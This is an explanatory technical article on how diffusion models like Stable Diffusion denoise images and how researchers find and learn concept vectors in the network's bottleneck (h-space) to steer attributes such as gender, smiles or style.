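# Concept vectors in the h-space of diffusion models

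## How a text-to-image diffusion model works, and where its h-space is

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, usually over some tens of steps, until a picture remains. In many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, the network narrows in the middle. The activations there (the numbers the network computes as it runs) form a space that *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) named h-space. Changing these activations tends to change the picture in ways that people can describe, such as adding a smile. A concept vector is a fixed list of numbers that brings out one such concept when added to the activations, without changing the model's weights. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image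 Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to learn a concept vector for any concept that a prompt can name.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from clean images and spoils them on purpose. Let x_0 be a clean image, as a long list of numbers, and let ε be a list of the same length filled with random draws from a normal distribution. The noisy image at timestep t is

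x_t = √α_t·x_0 + √(1−α_t)·ε

Here α_t is a preset number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises. Near t = 0, α_t is close to 1 and the image is almost clean. At the last timestep, T, it is close to 0 and almost only noise remains. At α_t = 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise. This notation follows *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020); many later papers write α_t with a bar over the α.

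The formula goes straight from x_0 to any x_t, so training does not have to add the noise step by step. The training program picks an image with its caption y, a random timestep and a random ε, mixes image and noise, and has the network estimate the noise from the mixture. That estimate is ε_θ(x_t, t, y), where θ stands for the network's weights. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

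‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the noise that went in and the network's estimate of it. The loss contains no term for smiles, ages or professions. But x_t is nothing more than a weighted sum of image and noise, so a good estimate of one is also a good estimate of the other. Solving the noising formula for the image gives

predicted x_0 = (x_t − √(1−α_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t, y)) / √α_t

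Early in generation this prediction is poor, because x_t is almost all noise. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network step by step, therefore moves only to a slightly lower noise level and then has the network estimate again:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1}·(predicted x_0) + √(1−α_{t−1})·ε_θ(x_t, t, y)

Song and colleagues describe the second term as the direction pointing to x_t. Together, the two terms are the noising formula with estimates in place of the true image and the true noise, and with α taken at timestep t−1. In its general form, the step also adds fresh random noise of size σ_t and shrinks the second term to √(1−α_{t−1}−σ_t²)·ε_θ to compensate.

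With σ_t = 0 the process is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Researchers can therefore run the network twice from the same noise and prompt, once with a change to the network and once without, and attribute every difference between the two pictures to that change.

Song and colleagues also found that the sampler can skip most timesteps. The training loss depends on how noisy each x_t is, not on the steps that produced it, so a network trained on a thousand timesteps can generate images using a small subset of them without retraining. They got high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster than with the earlier sampler.

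### One image through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Running all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued that much of it is wasted, because most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody perceives. They first trained a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and can restore it almost unchanged, and then ran diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion came out of this work. Its autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model. A 512×512 picture with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64×64 grid with four numbers per position. From here on, x_0 and x_t mean this compressed image. Generating a picture starts from 64×64×4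 random numbers, and the autoencoder's second half turns the finished x_0 into pixels at the end.

The denoising network itself is a U-Net. Its down-sampling blocks shrink the grid in stages while they lengthen the list of numbers at each position (the channels). A middle block works on the smallest grid. Up-sampling blocks then take the grid back to its original size, where the network puts out its noise estimate. The configuration file for version 1, of which Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, keeps a copy, sets 320 channels for the first stage and multiplies them by 1, 2, 4 and 4 over the four stages. For a 512×512 picture that gives the following sizes on the way down:

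| Place | Size | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Picture in pixels | 512×512×3 | 786,432 |
| Compressed image | 64×64×4 | 16,384 |
| U-Net, stage 1 | 64×64×320 | 1,310,720 |
| U-Net, stage 2 | 32×32×640 | 655,360 |
| U-Net, stage 3 | 16×16×1280 | 327,680 |
| U-Net, stage 4 and middle block | 8×8×1280 | 81,920 |

The middle block holds a sixteenth as many numbers as stage 1 but five times as many as the compressed image that entered the network, so "bottleneck" is a slightly misleading word for it. The grid shrinks most, and each of the 64 positions in the middle block corresponds to a patch of 64×64 pixels in the final picture.

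Information can also pass through a U-Net without going through the middle block. Skip connections copy the activations of each down-sampling stage directly to the up-sampling stage of the same size, which stacks them onto the activations it receives from the previous block. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion has twelve skip connections, which together carry about 6.6 million numbers per step, 81 times as many as the middle block outputs.

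Researchers look for concepts in the middle of the network partly because of its shape. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual hope for such mirrored networks, that the central layer comes to reflect abstract properties of the image. This layer is a plausible place for information about what the picture shows, because it has only an 8×8 grid and fine texture has a shorter route through the network. The loss does not require this, though, so experiments are needed to test whether it happens.

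### How the prompt gets in

Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained text encoder from a model called CLIP. The encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors of 768 numbers, one vector for each word or piece of a word. These vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers.

In such a layer, each position of the image grid produces a vector called a query, and each piece of the prompt produces two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key. A good match gives a large weight, and each position then receives the average of the values under its own weights. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues,

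Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the prompt "a doctor in a garden", positions where a figure is emerging can draw mostly on the value for "doctor", and positions around it on the value for "garden".

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the text enters the network at several resolutions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has cross-attention layers at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 in both the downsampling and upsampling paths, and another in the middle block. The middle block's output activations therefore already depend on the prompt, which also feeds into the upsampling layers that follow.

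On its own this conditioning is rather weak, and image generators nearly always strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program discards the caption at random for a fraction of the examples (10% in the last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network can estimate noise with a prompt and without one. During generation the sampler runs the network both ways at each step and exaggerates the difference:

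guided estimate = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + g·(ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

Here ∅ is an empty prompt and g is the guidance scale. At g = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate for the prompt. The sample code from CompVis uses g = 7.5, which extrapolates far beyond that estimate. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes them more alike.

A negative prompt uses the same arithmetic to keep something out of the image. It usually replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted thing, so each step moves away from the estimate for, say, "cars" and towards the estimate for "a city street". This often works better than writing "no cars" in the prompt, because text-to-image models of this generation handle negation badly.

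The U-Net takes in a noisy image and some text and puts out a noise estimate. Guidance and negative prompts both work on that estimate, while a concept vector acts inside the network.

### h-space, and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues define h as the activations right after the middle block, flattened into one vector. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 at its usual image size, h-space therefore has 1280×8×8 = 81,920 dimensions. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines h-space more broadly, as the bottleneck activations at all timesteps together, so an image made in 50 steps corresponds to a little over four million numbers. The difference matters for steering, because one can look for a separate change at each timestep or, as Li and colleagues do, use the same change throughout.

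Some papers, such as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), write the noise estimate as ε_θ(x_t, t; h_t) to show where an edit acts. The noise estimate occurs in both terms of the sampling step, so a change to h affects both unless the sampler computes one of them from the unchanged h. As the notation shows, the estimate also depends on x_t. The up-sampling blocks receive h and, through the skip connections, features that the down-sampling blocks computed from x_t, so h alone does not determine the image.

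Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, tested how much of the image h determines. They ran the deterministic sampler backwards on two photographs to find the starting noise that reproduces each. Then they regenerated the first photograph from its own noise, but at every step they used the second photograph's h to compute the predicted clean image, and left the rest of the step unchanged. The results showed the person from the second photograph with colours and background from the first. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* likewise reports that swapping h changes the meaning of the picture but not its background.

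The swapped pictures were also badly distorted. Jeong and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between h and the skip connections. The overall magnitude of h correlates with that of skip features from the same image, at roughly 0.3 or more and most strongly in the early, noisy steps, but its correlation with that of skip features from another image is about zero. When they added the second image's h to the first instead of replacing it, the distortion was much milder. This is mildly encouraging for concept vectors, which are also added to h rather than replacing it. But these experiments used models without text prompts, so the results may not carry over to Stable Diffusion.

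Li and colleagues set skip connections aside in a footnote because they seem to matter less for compact semantic information. The swapping experiments support this for the main subject of a picture. But changes to the middle block may still affect colour and general look. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to steer the artistic style of a latent diffusion model, and finds that paintings cluster by artist there at each of the four noise levels it compares. So content and style are not neatly divided between h and the skip connections.

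Adding a vector to an activation means adding each entry of the vector to the corresponding number in a layer's output, then running the rest of the network on the result. In h-space, this means replacing h with h + λc at every timestep, where c is the fixed concept vector and the scale λ sets how strongly it acts.

Adding one fixed vector is a very simple operation compared with a network that has hundreds of millions of weights. A concept such as "female" or "old" looks different in every picture, yet the same 81,920 numbers would have to produce it for a doctor and for a farmer, in the first noisy steps and in the last. How often does this work, for which concepts, and with what side effects? When it does work, is that because concepts really are straight lines in the network's activations, or is a push in roughly the right direction enough? The answers apply mainly to U-Nets, since most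 newer image models use a diffusion transformer, which has no bottleneck.

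## How meaningful directions in h-space were first found

The first directions in h-space came from work on photo editing. Kwon and colleagues wanted to make a face in a photograph smile or look younger without changing the diffusion model's weights. Their models took no text prompt, and most generated only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, already allowed this kind of edit. A GAN turns one list of numbers into a picture in a single pass, and moving that list in a suitable direction adds a smile to almost any face. Earlier attempts to optimise the starting noise x_T of a diffusion model, the apparent counterpart to that list, had produced distorted pictures or the wrong edit.

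### The asymmetric step

Another option is to shift the noise estimate at every timestep. Each sampling step uses this estimate twice, though: once to predict the clean image and once to put some noise back. If Δε is the shift, the next noisy image changes by

(√(1−α_{t−1}) − √α_{t−1}·√(1−α_t)/√α_t)·Δε

Neighbouring timesteps have almost the same α, so the two parts nearly cancel. For example, when α_t = 0.25 and α_{t−1} = 0.2525, only about 0.6% of the shift remains. Kwon and colleagues also checked this on a picture by adding random noise to the estimate in both places, and they got almost the same picture.

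They got around the problem by using the changed estimate in one place only:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1}·P_t(ε_θ(x_t, t | Δh_t)) + √(1−α_{t−1})·ε_θ(x_t, t)

Here P_t is the formula for the predicted clean image, and Δh_t is the shift that the sampler adds to the bottleneck activations at timestep t. The second term uses the noise estimate from the unedited network. In the example above, about 87% of the change in the noise estimate now gets through. Kwon and colleagues call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It takes more computation because the network has to run twice at every edited step.

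The cancellation argument is weaker than it looks, because ordinary denoising also works through that small leftover effect, which adds up over hundreds of steps. A shift that pushes the same way each time can add up too. Cancellation is also less complete when the sampler takes 50 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, René Haas and colleagues compared edits with and without the asymmetric step and found them very similar after adjusting the scale. The step therefore amplifies edits in h-space but isn't needed to make them. Haas and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, which halved the computation.

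### Supervising the shift with CLIP

To find a Δh_t that makes a face smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, which has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the two encoders' outputs can be compared.

For a smile, the two descriptions were "face" and "smiling face". Let ΔT be the difference between their CLIP text vectors, and ΔI the difference between the CLIP image vectors of the edited and the original picture. Training minimises

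λ_CLIP·(1 − ΔI·ΔT / (‖ΔI‖‖ΔT‖)) + λ_recon·|P_edit − P_source|

The first part is smallest when the picture changes in the same direction as the text. The second penalises any difference between the two predicted clean images, P_edit and P_source, which discourages changes that aren't needed to add the smile. The two λs are weights, unrelated to the scale λ of a concept vector. Because the loss uses predicted clean images, it can be applied at every timestep during training without first generating the finished picture.

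Optimising a separate Δh_t for each timestep worked, but it took many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer network for each attribute that computes Δh_t from h_t and t. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. Because the shift depends on h_t and t, it can differ between images and timesteps, so their main method doesn't use a concept vector in the strict sense.

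The shift also acts only early in generation, when the main content forms. It ran from timestep 1000 down to 513 for "smiling face" and down to 321 for "self-portrait by Frida Kahlo", which is a much larger change.

Eighty people compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, and in 63% for Pixar characters and Neanderthals, which were not in the training pictures. The h-space edits mostly changed the main object and seldom affected the overall style or surrounding objects.

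Kwon and colleagues also tried shifting other layers of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts in the layers just before and after the bottleneck could produce the edit, but good training settings were hard to find, and shifts in later layers caused severe artefacts. This is some of the better evidence for using the bottleneck, because they used the same loss for every layer and tuned its weights for each one, but it consists of example images from the training set.

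### The four properties

Kwon and colleagues reported four properties of h-space that made it interesting beyond photo editing. Each is relevant to whether one fixed vector could be enough.

Homogeneity means that the same shift has the same effect on different pictures. They optimised Δh_t to make one face smile, then added the same Δh_t while generating other faces, which also smiled. When they did this with a shift to the noise estimate instead, the other faces came out distorted. They also averaged the small network's shifts over 20 pictures, and the average worked almost as well as a shift computed for each picture.

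In tests of linearity, multiplying the smile shift by different numbers made the smile grow or shrink gradually. Negative multiples changed the expression in the opposite direction, although training had used only the positive direction. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" gave a face with all three attributes.

Robustness here means that pictures stay realistic when h-space is shifted. Replacing the smile shift with a random vector of the same length changed the faces only slightly and kept them realistic. Random vectors three times as long changed the pictures in more varied ways, but they still looked realistic. In the noise estimate, a random vector as long as the smile shift in that space ruined the picture. However, Haas and colleagues later found that random directions in h-space degrade faces at larger scales.

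The fourth property, consistency across timesteps, matters most for concept vectors. Kwon and colleagues took the shifts already averaged over 20 pictures and averaged them again over the T_e timesteps of the editing interval:

Δh_global = (1/T_e)·Σ_t Δh_t^mean

This leaves a single list of numbers, shared by every picture and every edited step, which is effectively a concept vector. It gave nearly the same edits as the full method, sometimes with small differences in details such as hair. The edits matched less closely for attributes outside the training pictures, and the distance between Δh_t and the global average grew as generation went on. Kwon and colleagues preferred the full method for quality and suggested the global vector as a simpler compromise.

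All four demonstrations rest mainly on example pictures. Nobody counted how often, for instance, a smile vector from one face failed on another. Most of the models were also trained on only one kind of object, which makes homogeneity easier to achieve. It was harder with a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. One orange, many oranges and a cut orange all had different latents, and Kwon and colleagues had to train on a set of similar pictures to find a direction. Text-to-image models may have the same problem, since they cover far more than ImageNet does.

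### Directions without text

CLIP can only find directions for concepts that someone has already thought to describe. Haas and colleagues looked for directions in the activations themselves. They mostly used a model trained on faces, with 512×8×8 = 32,768 numbers in its bottleneck at each timestep. When they swapped h between two generated faces, some features, including gender, swapped too. They also subtracted the activations of a non-smiling face from those of a smiling one and added a fifth of the difference to those of a third face, which made it smile.

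Their simplest method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They generated many faces and recorded h_t for each one. At each timestep, the first component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ_i (v·(h_t^(i) − h̄_t))²

where h_t^(i) is the activation for face i and h̄_t is the average over all faces. Each further component does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. To edit a picture, they added the component with the same rank at every timestep. Several of these directions turned out to control pose, age, gender or smile, although the method had seen no labels at all.

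Principal components mostly capture differences that affect the whole face. For smaller edits, Haas and colleagues worked from one picture at a time and looked for the shifts in h_t that change the noise estimate most. The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number, contains this information:

J_t = ∂ε_θ(x_t, h_t)/∂h_t = U_t·Σ_t·V_tᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of J_t. The columns of V_t are orthogonal directions in h-space, and Σ_t contains the size of the response to each. The directions that change the noise estimate most also change the predicted clean image most, because at a given timestep the two responses differ only by a constant factor.

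For the face model, J_t would have about 6.4 billion entries, so Haas and colleagues avoided computing it. They multiplied a random vector v by J_tᵀJ_t using two derivative calculations, rescaled the result, and repeated these steps until v converged to the strongest direction. They found several directions at once by tracking several vectors kept at right angles to each other. To find edits for one region, such as the mouth, they multiplied the noise estimate by a mask that is zero outside that region.

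This gave directions for opening and closing the eyes, raising the eyebrows and moving the mouth. A direction found from one face at one timestep also worked when applied at every timestep, and it had similar effects on other faces. These results support the homogeneity and consistency of h-space without relying on CLIP or a trained shift network.

Both searches did worse on churches and bedrooms, where the directions still changed the pictures but in ways that were harder to name. Haas and colleagues attribute this to less structured training data. Photographs in face collections are aligned, so the mouth falls in roughly the same cells of the 8×8 grid every time, whereas a church tower can be anywhere. A fixed vector adds the same numbers to the same cells in every picture, so alignment probably helps it a lot. Churches do have usable directions, though. Kwon and colleagues averaged shifts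 for "temple" and "Gothic church" over 20 pictures, and the resulting global vectors worked much like the full method. At least part of the problem is that the directions of greatest variation need not be ones people can name.

Haas and colleagues' third method starts from labelled examples. It takes n pictures with an attribute and n without it, and averages the differences between their activations:

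v = (1/n)·Σ_i (q_i⁺ − q_i⁻)

Here q_i⁺ and q_i⁻ are the activations at all timesteps for a picture with the attribute and one without. An existing classifier for 40 facial attributes scored generated faces, and the highest- and lowest-scoring faces served as the examples. The formula also works with the starting noise x_T, so the two spaces can be compared directly. The smile direction settled after a few examples in h-space, while a similar effect in x_T took more than 200. This comparison, too, was made by eye and for one attribute, but the gap is large.

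Averages pick up whatever else the two groups differ in. The direction for glasses also made people look older, because glasses and age go together in the training pictures. Haas and colleagues removed the part of one direction v₁ that lies along another direction v₂:

v₁⊥₂ = v₁ − (v₁·v₂/‖v₂‖²)·v₂

In their tests this greatly reduced the unwanted changes, though not to zero.

### Later ways to find a direction

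Later in 2023, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a network to find many directions at once without labels. The network shifts h along one of K directions by a random amount. A second network, the reconstructor, takes the pictures from before and after the shift and predicts which direction was used and how far h moved. Training the two together favours directions with clearly different effects. A third network penalises unrealistic pictures. When Zhang and colleagues used a simpler penalty instead, every picture collapsed into a fixed, meaningless pattern.

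For faces, with K = 256, the reconstructor identified the direction 93% of the time. Human assessors then scored each direction on whether its effect was smooth, consistent and easy to interpret, and the average was only 0.28 out of 1. For handwritten digits, with K = 32, the reconstructor did worse (77%) but the human score was higher (0.52). A network can often distinguish directions whose effects people find hard to interpret. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used a related unsupervised method, but it edits the noisy image x_t instead of h.

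In a text-to-image model, the prompt can serve as the label for a direction. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a prompt and recorded h. Ordinary activations were too noisy and too dependent on the timestep, so they used an add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in one step. They subtracted the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" and added the result while generating a king, a farmer and a scientist, all of whom came out as women. This method requires no training for each concept, and nobody has to inspect the directions to label them.

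SCALEX is mainly used to measure bias, by testing whether the activations for "a doctor" lie closer to those for "a male doctor" or "a female doctor". These distances only roughly match the share of women in the generated pictures. The activations for pilots leaned most strongly towards male, and about 2% of the pilots in the pictures were female, while those for teachers had almost no lean, and 58% of the teachers were female. But 45% of doctors in the pictures were female, against 12% of chefs, even though the activations for doctors leaned slightly more towards male.

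Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, went back to labelled examples. They add a little noise to labelled photographs and record the activations, usually in the last block before the bottleneck. A learning method, the Recursive Feature Machine, then finds a direction that separates the target class from the rest, and the sampler adds this direction at the middle and late timesteps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the full method produced the intended class 96.6% of the time, against 77.1% for the strongest earlier method that used ready-made classifiers during generation. Four bird species were much harder, and the corresponding figures were 14.1% and 2.2%. The full method also corrects the image separately at high noise, but the activation direction alone reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

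Their measurements only partly support the claim that directions are consistent across timesteps. Directions learned at low noise were similar to those learned at medium noise, but not to those learned at high noise. Estimation error may explain part of this mismatch, because at high noise the activations of noised photographs contain almost no information about the class, so any direction learned from them is unreliable.

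In 2023 there was still no easy way to find a direction for an arbitrary concept. Unsupervised methods produced many directions, but someone had to look at the images and label each direction by hand, and the concept they wanted might not be among them. Supervised methods started from a named concept but needed another model each time, either CLIP to compare images with a description or a classifier to sort the examples. The classifier that Haas and colleagues used covered 40 facial attributes, so it couldn't sort examples of a concept such as "violence" or "a city street without cars".

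## Learning a vector for a named concept

Stable Diffusion can draw most things people can name, so Li and colleagues use it to produce the labelled examples for their method. They generate pictures of a concept from a prompt that names it, take the name out of the prompt, and search for the vector that best makes up for the missing name. The search needs no human labels, no classifier and no second model to compare pictures with descriptions.

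### Making the training pairs

To learn a vector for the concept "female", Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a woman", with a guidance scale of 7.5. They then paired each picture with the prompt "a photo of a person", which leaves out the gender. They call the first prompt y⁺, the second y⁻ and the pictures x⁺. They learned five vectors this way for their experiments on bias, two for gender and three for race, all with "person" in the second prompt.

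Nobody checks the pictures, so any that fail to show a woman stay in the training set. Such failures are probably rare for gender, but the method requires that the model can already draw the concept from some prompt.

Someone who has learned a vector for "female" from pictures of "a person" can add it when the prompt asks for a doctor or a manager, without rewriting the prompt. The two prompts used to learn a vector can also differ by a negative prompt instead of a word. Li and colleagues made "anti-" vectors this way for content they wanted to keep out of images.

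### Fitting the vector

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a picture and its shortened prompt, a random timestep t and some random noise ε.
2. Mix the picture and the noise to get x_t⁺.
3. Run the U-Net on x_t⁺ with the shortened prompt, adding the vector c to the output of the middle block.
4. Measure the squared error between the network's noise estimate and ε.
5. Change c slightly to reduce this error, and leave every weight of the model as it is.

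The vector starts as 1280×8×8 random numbers, and Li and colleagues ran 10,000 of these steps for each concept. In their notation, the result they want is

c* = argmin_c Σ_{x,y} Σ_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t⁺, t, π(y⁻), c)‖²

The notation argmin_c means the value of c that minimizes the sum over the training pairs and timesteps, and π is the text encoder. Stable Diffusion was trained with the same loss, but here its weights are fixed and only c can change.

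To find out how to change c, the program computes the gradient of the squared error L from a single step. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂c = −2·J_tᵀ·(ε − ε_θ)

J_t is the Jacobian that Haas and colleagues used to search for directions. The calculation carries the remaining error back through the up-sampling blocks to where c enters. It can stop there because nothing earlier in the network depends on c at that step.

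The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so minimising the loss means subtracting it:

c ← c − η·∂L/∂c

where η is a small step size. The pseudocode in the appendix of the paper has a plus sign instead. Take a toy loss of (2 − c)² with c = 0 and η = 0.1. The gradient is −4, so subtracting moves c to 0.4, closer to the minimum at 2, while adding moves it to −0.4. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the formula for c* asks for a minimum and the learned vectors do produce their concepts. The same pseudocode also simplifies the noising step to x_0 + βε, which doesn't shrink the image as the noise grows. Anyone reimplementing the method from the appendix should use the minus sign and the usual noising formula.

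Training selects the vector c for its effect on the noise estimate. Haas and colleagues instead took the difference between two sets of activations, using labelled faces, and Zeng and colleagues did the same with pairs of prompts. Such a difference describes how the activations vary between, say, men and women, but some of that variation may have little effect on the picture.

Parts of c that barely affect the noise estimate get almost no gradient, so some of their random initial values can remain after training. Two runs could therefore produce vectors that look different but have much the same effect. Starting c at zero would avoid most of these leftover differences.

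### Why the vector takes up the missing word

The loss doesn't mention gender, so it may not be obvious why c should end up representing "female". It helps to look at the best noise estimate anyone could make. A noisy picture is compatible with many clean pictures, and each of these implies a different ε. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of all these possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Call it ε* when the possible pictures are those generated for "a photo of a woman". The average loss then splits into two parts:

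E‖ε − ε_θ‖² = E‖ε − ε*‖² + E‖ε* − ε_θ‖²

E is the average over pictures, timesteps and noise. The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible estimate, and c does not affect it. Training can therefore reduce only the second part, the gap between the best estimate for pictures of women and the network's estimate for the shortened prompt.

Given the prompt "a photo of a person" and a very noisy picture, the network estimates a blend of everyone the prompt could describe, perhaps mostly men. Every training picture shows a woman, so its estimates are wrong in a similar way each time. The weights and the prompt are fixed, so training can correct this error only by changing the vector c.

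Because c is the same for every picture, it works well for correcting errors that recur. Details particular to one picture, such as a red coat or a beach, push c in different directions, and over 1,000 pictures these pushes mostly cancel. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) reuses the objective on models trained on coloured shapes, and likewise describes the vector as reconciling what the prompt means with what the images show.

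If the program instead paired the pictures with their full prompt, "a photo of a woman", the network would already have the information about gender, and c would have little to correct. So the concept that c represents depends on both the full prompt and what the shortened prompt leaves out.

The objective is also why Li and colleagues can use an ordinary sampler, without the asymmetric step of Kwon and colleagues. Training has made the noise estimate with c more accurate for pictures of women, and the ordinary sampling formula should use the most accurate estimate available in both places.

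### What else gets into the vector

By the same reasoning, c can take up anything that the training pictures share and the shortened prompt leaves out. Suppose most of the generated women are young, have long hair and look into the camera, and that this is less common in pictures of "a person". Then encoding youth, hair and gaze in c also reduces the loss, and nothing in the objective separates them from gender. Haas and colleagues ran into the same problem when their direction for glasses also made people older. This is a problem for a vector meant to reduce bias, because a "female" vector may also carry Stable Diffusion's stereotype of a woman.

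The vector has plenty of room for such extras. It has 81,920 numbers, over a hundred times as many as the text encoder uses for one token. It also has separate numbers for each of the 64 cells of the bottleneck grid, so it can store where something usually appears in the image as well as what it is.

This happened in a test with real photographs. CelebA is a collection of about 202,000 face photographs, each labelled with 40 attributes. To learn "male", Li and colleagues paired the photographs labelled male with the prompt "a face" and trained a vector as before. They also learned vectors for young, smile and eyeglasses. When they added these vectors to pictures of scientists, lawyers and nurses, the attributes appeared, but the pictures also changed in ways the attributes didn't require. Li and colleagues attribute these extra changes to the position of the face, which is in the centre of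 most of the photographs. The prompt "a face" doesn't specify that position, so the vectors encoded it too. They show the effect in example pictures but don't measure its size.

This leakage is a good reason to train on generated pictures, because the same model then produces both the pictures and the noise estimates for the shortened prompt. If the model tends to centre faces for "a person" as well as for "a woman", its noise estimate already accounts for the centring, so c doesn't need to encode it. With CelebA, by contrast, any consistent difference between the photographs and the pictures Stable Diffusion usually generates for "a face" can end up in the vector, including differences in cropping, lighting or camera quality.

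Generated pictures do not perfectly match the shortened prompt either. Stable Diffusion makes them with guidance, while the training loss uses the noise estimate without guidance. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance makes pictures more alike, so c may also capture some of the typical look of guided pictures. A more detailed shortened prompt might reduce other kinds of leakage. For example, if the prompt for the CelebA photographs mentioned a centred, close-up face, the vector would have less to add.

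### One vector for every timestep and picture

Li and colleagues use one vector per concept at all timesteps, citing Kwon and colleagues' finding that directions in h-space stay about the same throughout generation. They also wanted to use only a linear operation, to show how much such a simple method can do in h-space.

Kwon and colleagues call the shifts only "roughly consistent". Zhang and colleagues later repeated Kwon's averaging test with directions found without labels. In two examples with photographs of faces, a single global average had almost the same effect as separate averages for each timestep.

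In Stable Diffusion, the activations depend strongly on the timestep, which Zeng and colleagues had to work around. This doesn't rule out a constant vector, because the activations for men and women could both change a lot during generation while the difference between them stayed about the same. But the dependence does make consistency in a face model fairly weak evidence about a text-to-image model.

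A single vector has to work for every picture and prompt, and its length and direction have to work at every timestep. The small network that Kwon and colleagues trained for each attribute avoids these constraints.

Li and colleagues optimise the shared vector directly, so training finds the best compromise even if the ideal direction changes from one timestep to the next. A vector that works therefore shows that one compromise is good enough to bring out the concept, but it is not good evidence that the ideal directions agree.

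Some timesteps also have more influence on this compromise than others. Combining the noising formula with the formula for the predicted image gives

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = (α_t / (1−α_t))·‖x_0 − predicted x_0‖²

The loss multiplies the squared error in the predicted image by about 0.01 at α_t = 0.01, where the picture is almost all noise, and by 9 at α_t = 0.9. Knowing that the picture shows a woman helps most at the noisiest steps, but errors there add little to the loss. Near the end of denoising, errors have much more weight, but x_t already shows a woman, so the missing word makes little difference. The steps in between therefore probably shape c the most.

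A shared vector is also much easier to fit. A separate vector for each of a thousand training timesteps would mean learning about 82 million numbers per concept. The pseudocode draws one timestep per training step, so 10,000 steps would update each separate vector only about ten times, but would update a shared vector 10,000 times.

### How many pictures, and which prompts

Li and colleagues tested how much training data the method needs by learning gender vectors from different numbers of pictures. They then added the vectors while generating pictures of people in 36 professions and measured the deviation ratio Δ, which is 0 when men and women appear equally often and 1 when everyone has the same gender. Using more than about 200 training pictures made little difference. The main experiments used 1,000, which seems to be more than the method needs, at least for gender.

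They also varied the prompts, keeping the total at 1,000 pictures each time. They picked 30 professions that were not among the 36 in the test, such as chef, firefighter and geologist, and generated training pictures from prompts like "a female firefighter". Vectors learned from a single profession did worse than a vector learned from "a person". Mixing professions helped slightly, but less than adding more pictures did.

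The weakness of single professions fits with how the vector is trained. Training on firefighters favors any correction that turns a typical firefighter into a typical female firefighter, whether or not it would also suit a teacher. The size of the correction can also differ, because the noise estimate has to move further for a profession whose pictures nearly all show men than for "a person". "Person" is probably a good choice because it leaves out little besides the concept and doesn't tie the vector to a uniform or a workplace.

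Both tests use gender, which is visible in most pictures of people and easy for Stable Diffusion to draw. A broader concept may need more data, or more than one vector. Li and colleagues found it hard to optimise a single vector for "safety", so they learned one for each kind of inappropriate content. Pictures without violence and pictures without nudity have little in common, so there may be no recurring error for one vector to correct.

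### What "without retraining" means

The method does not retrain Stable Diffusion's weights, so the model behaves as it originally did when the vector is not added. However, each concept still needs its own optimisation, and every training step backpropagates gradients through part of the network.

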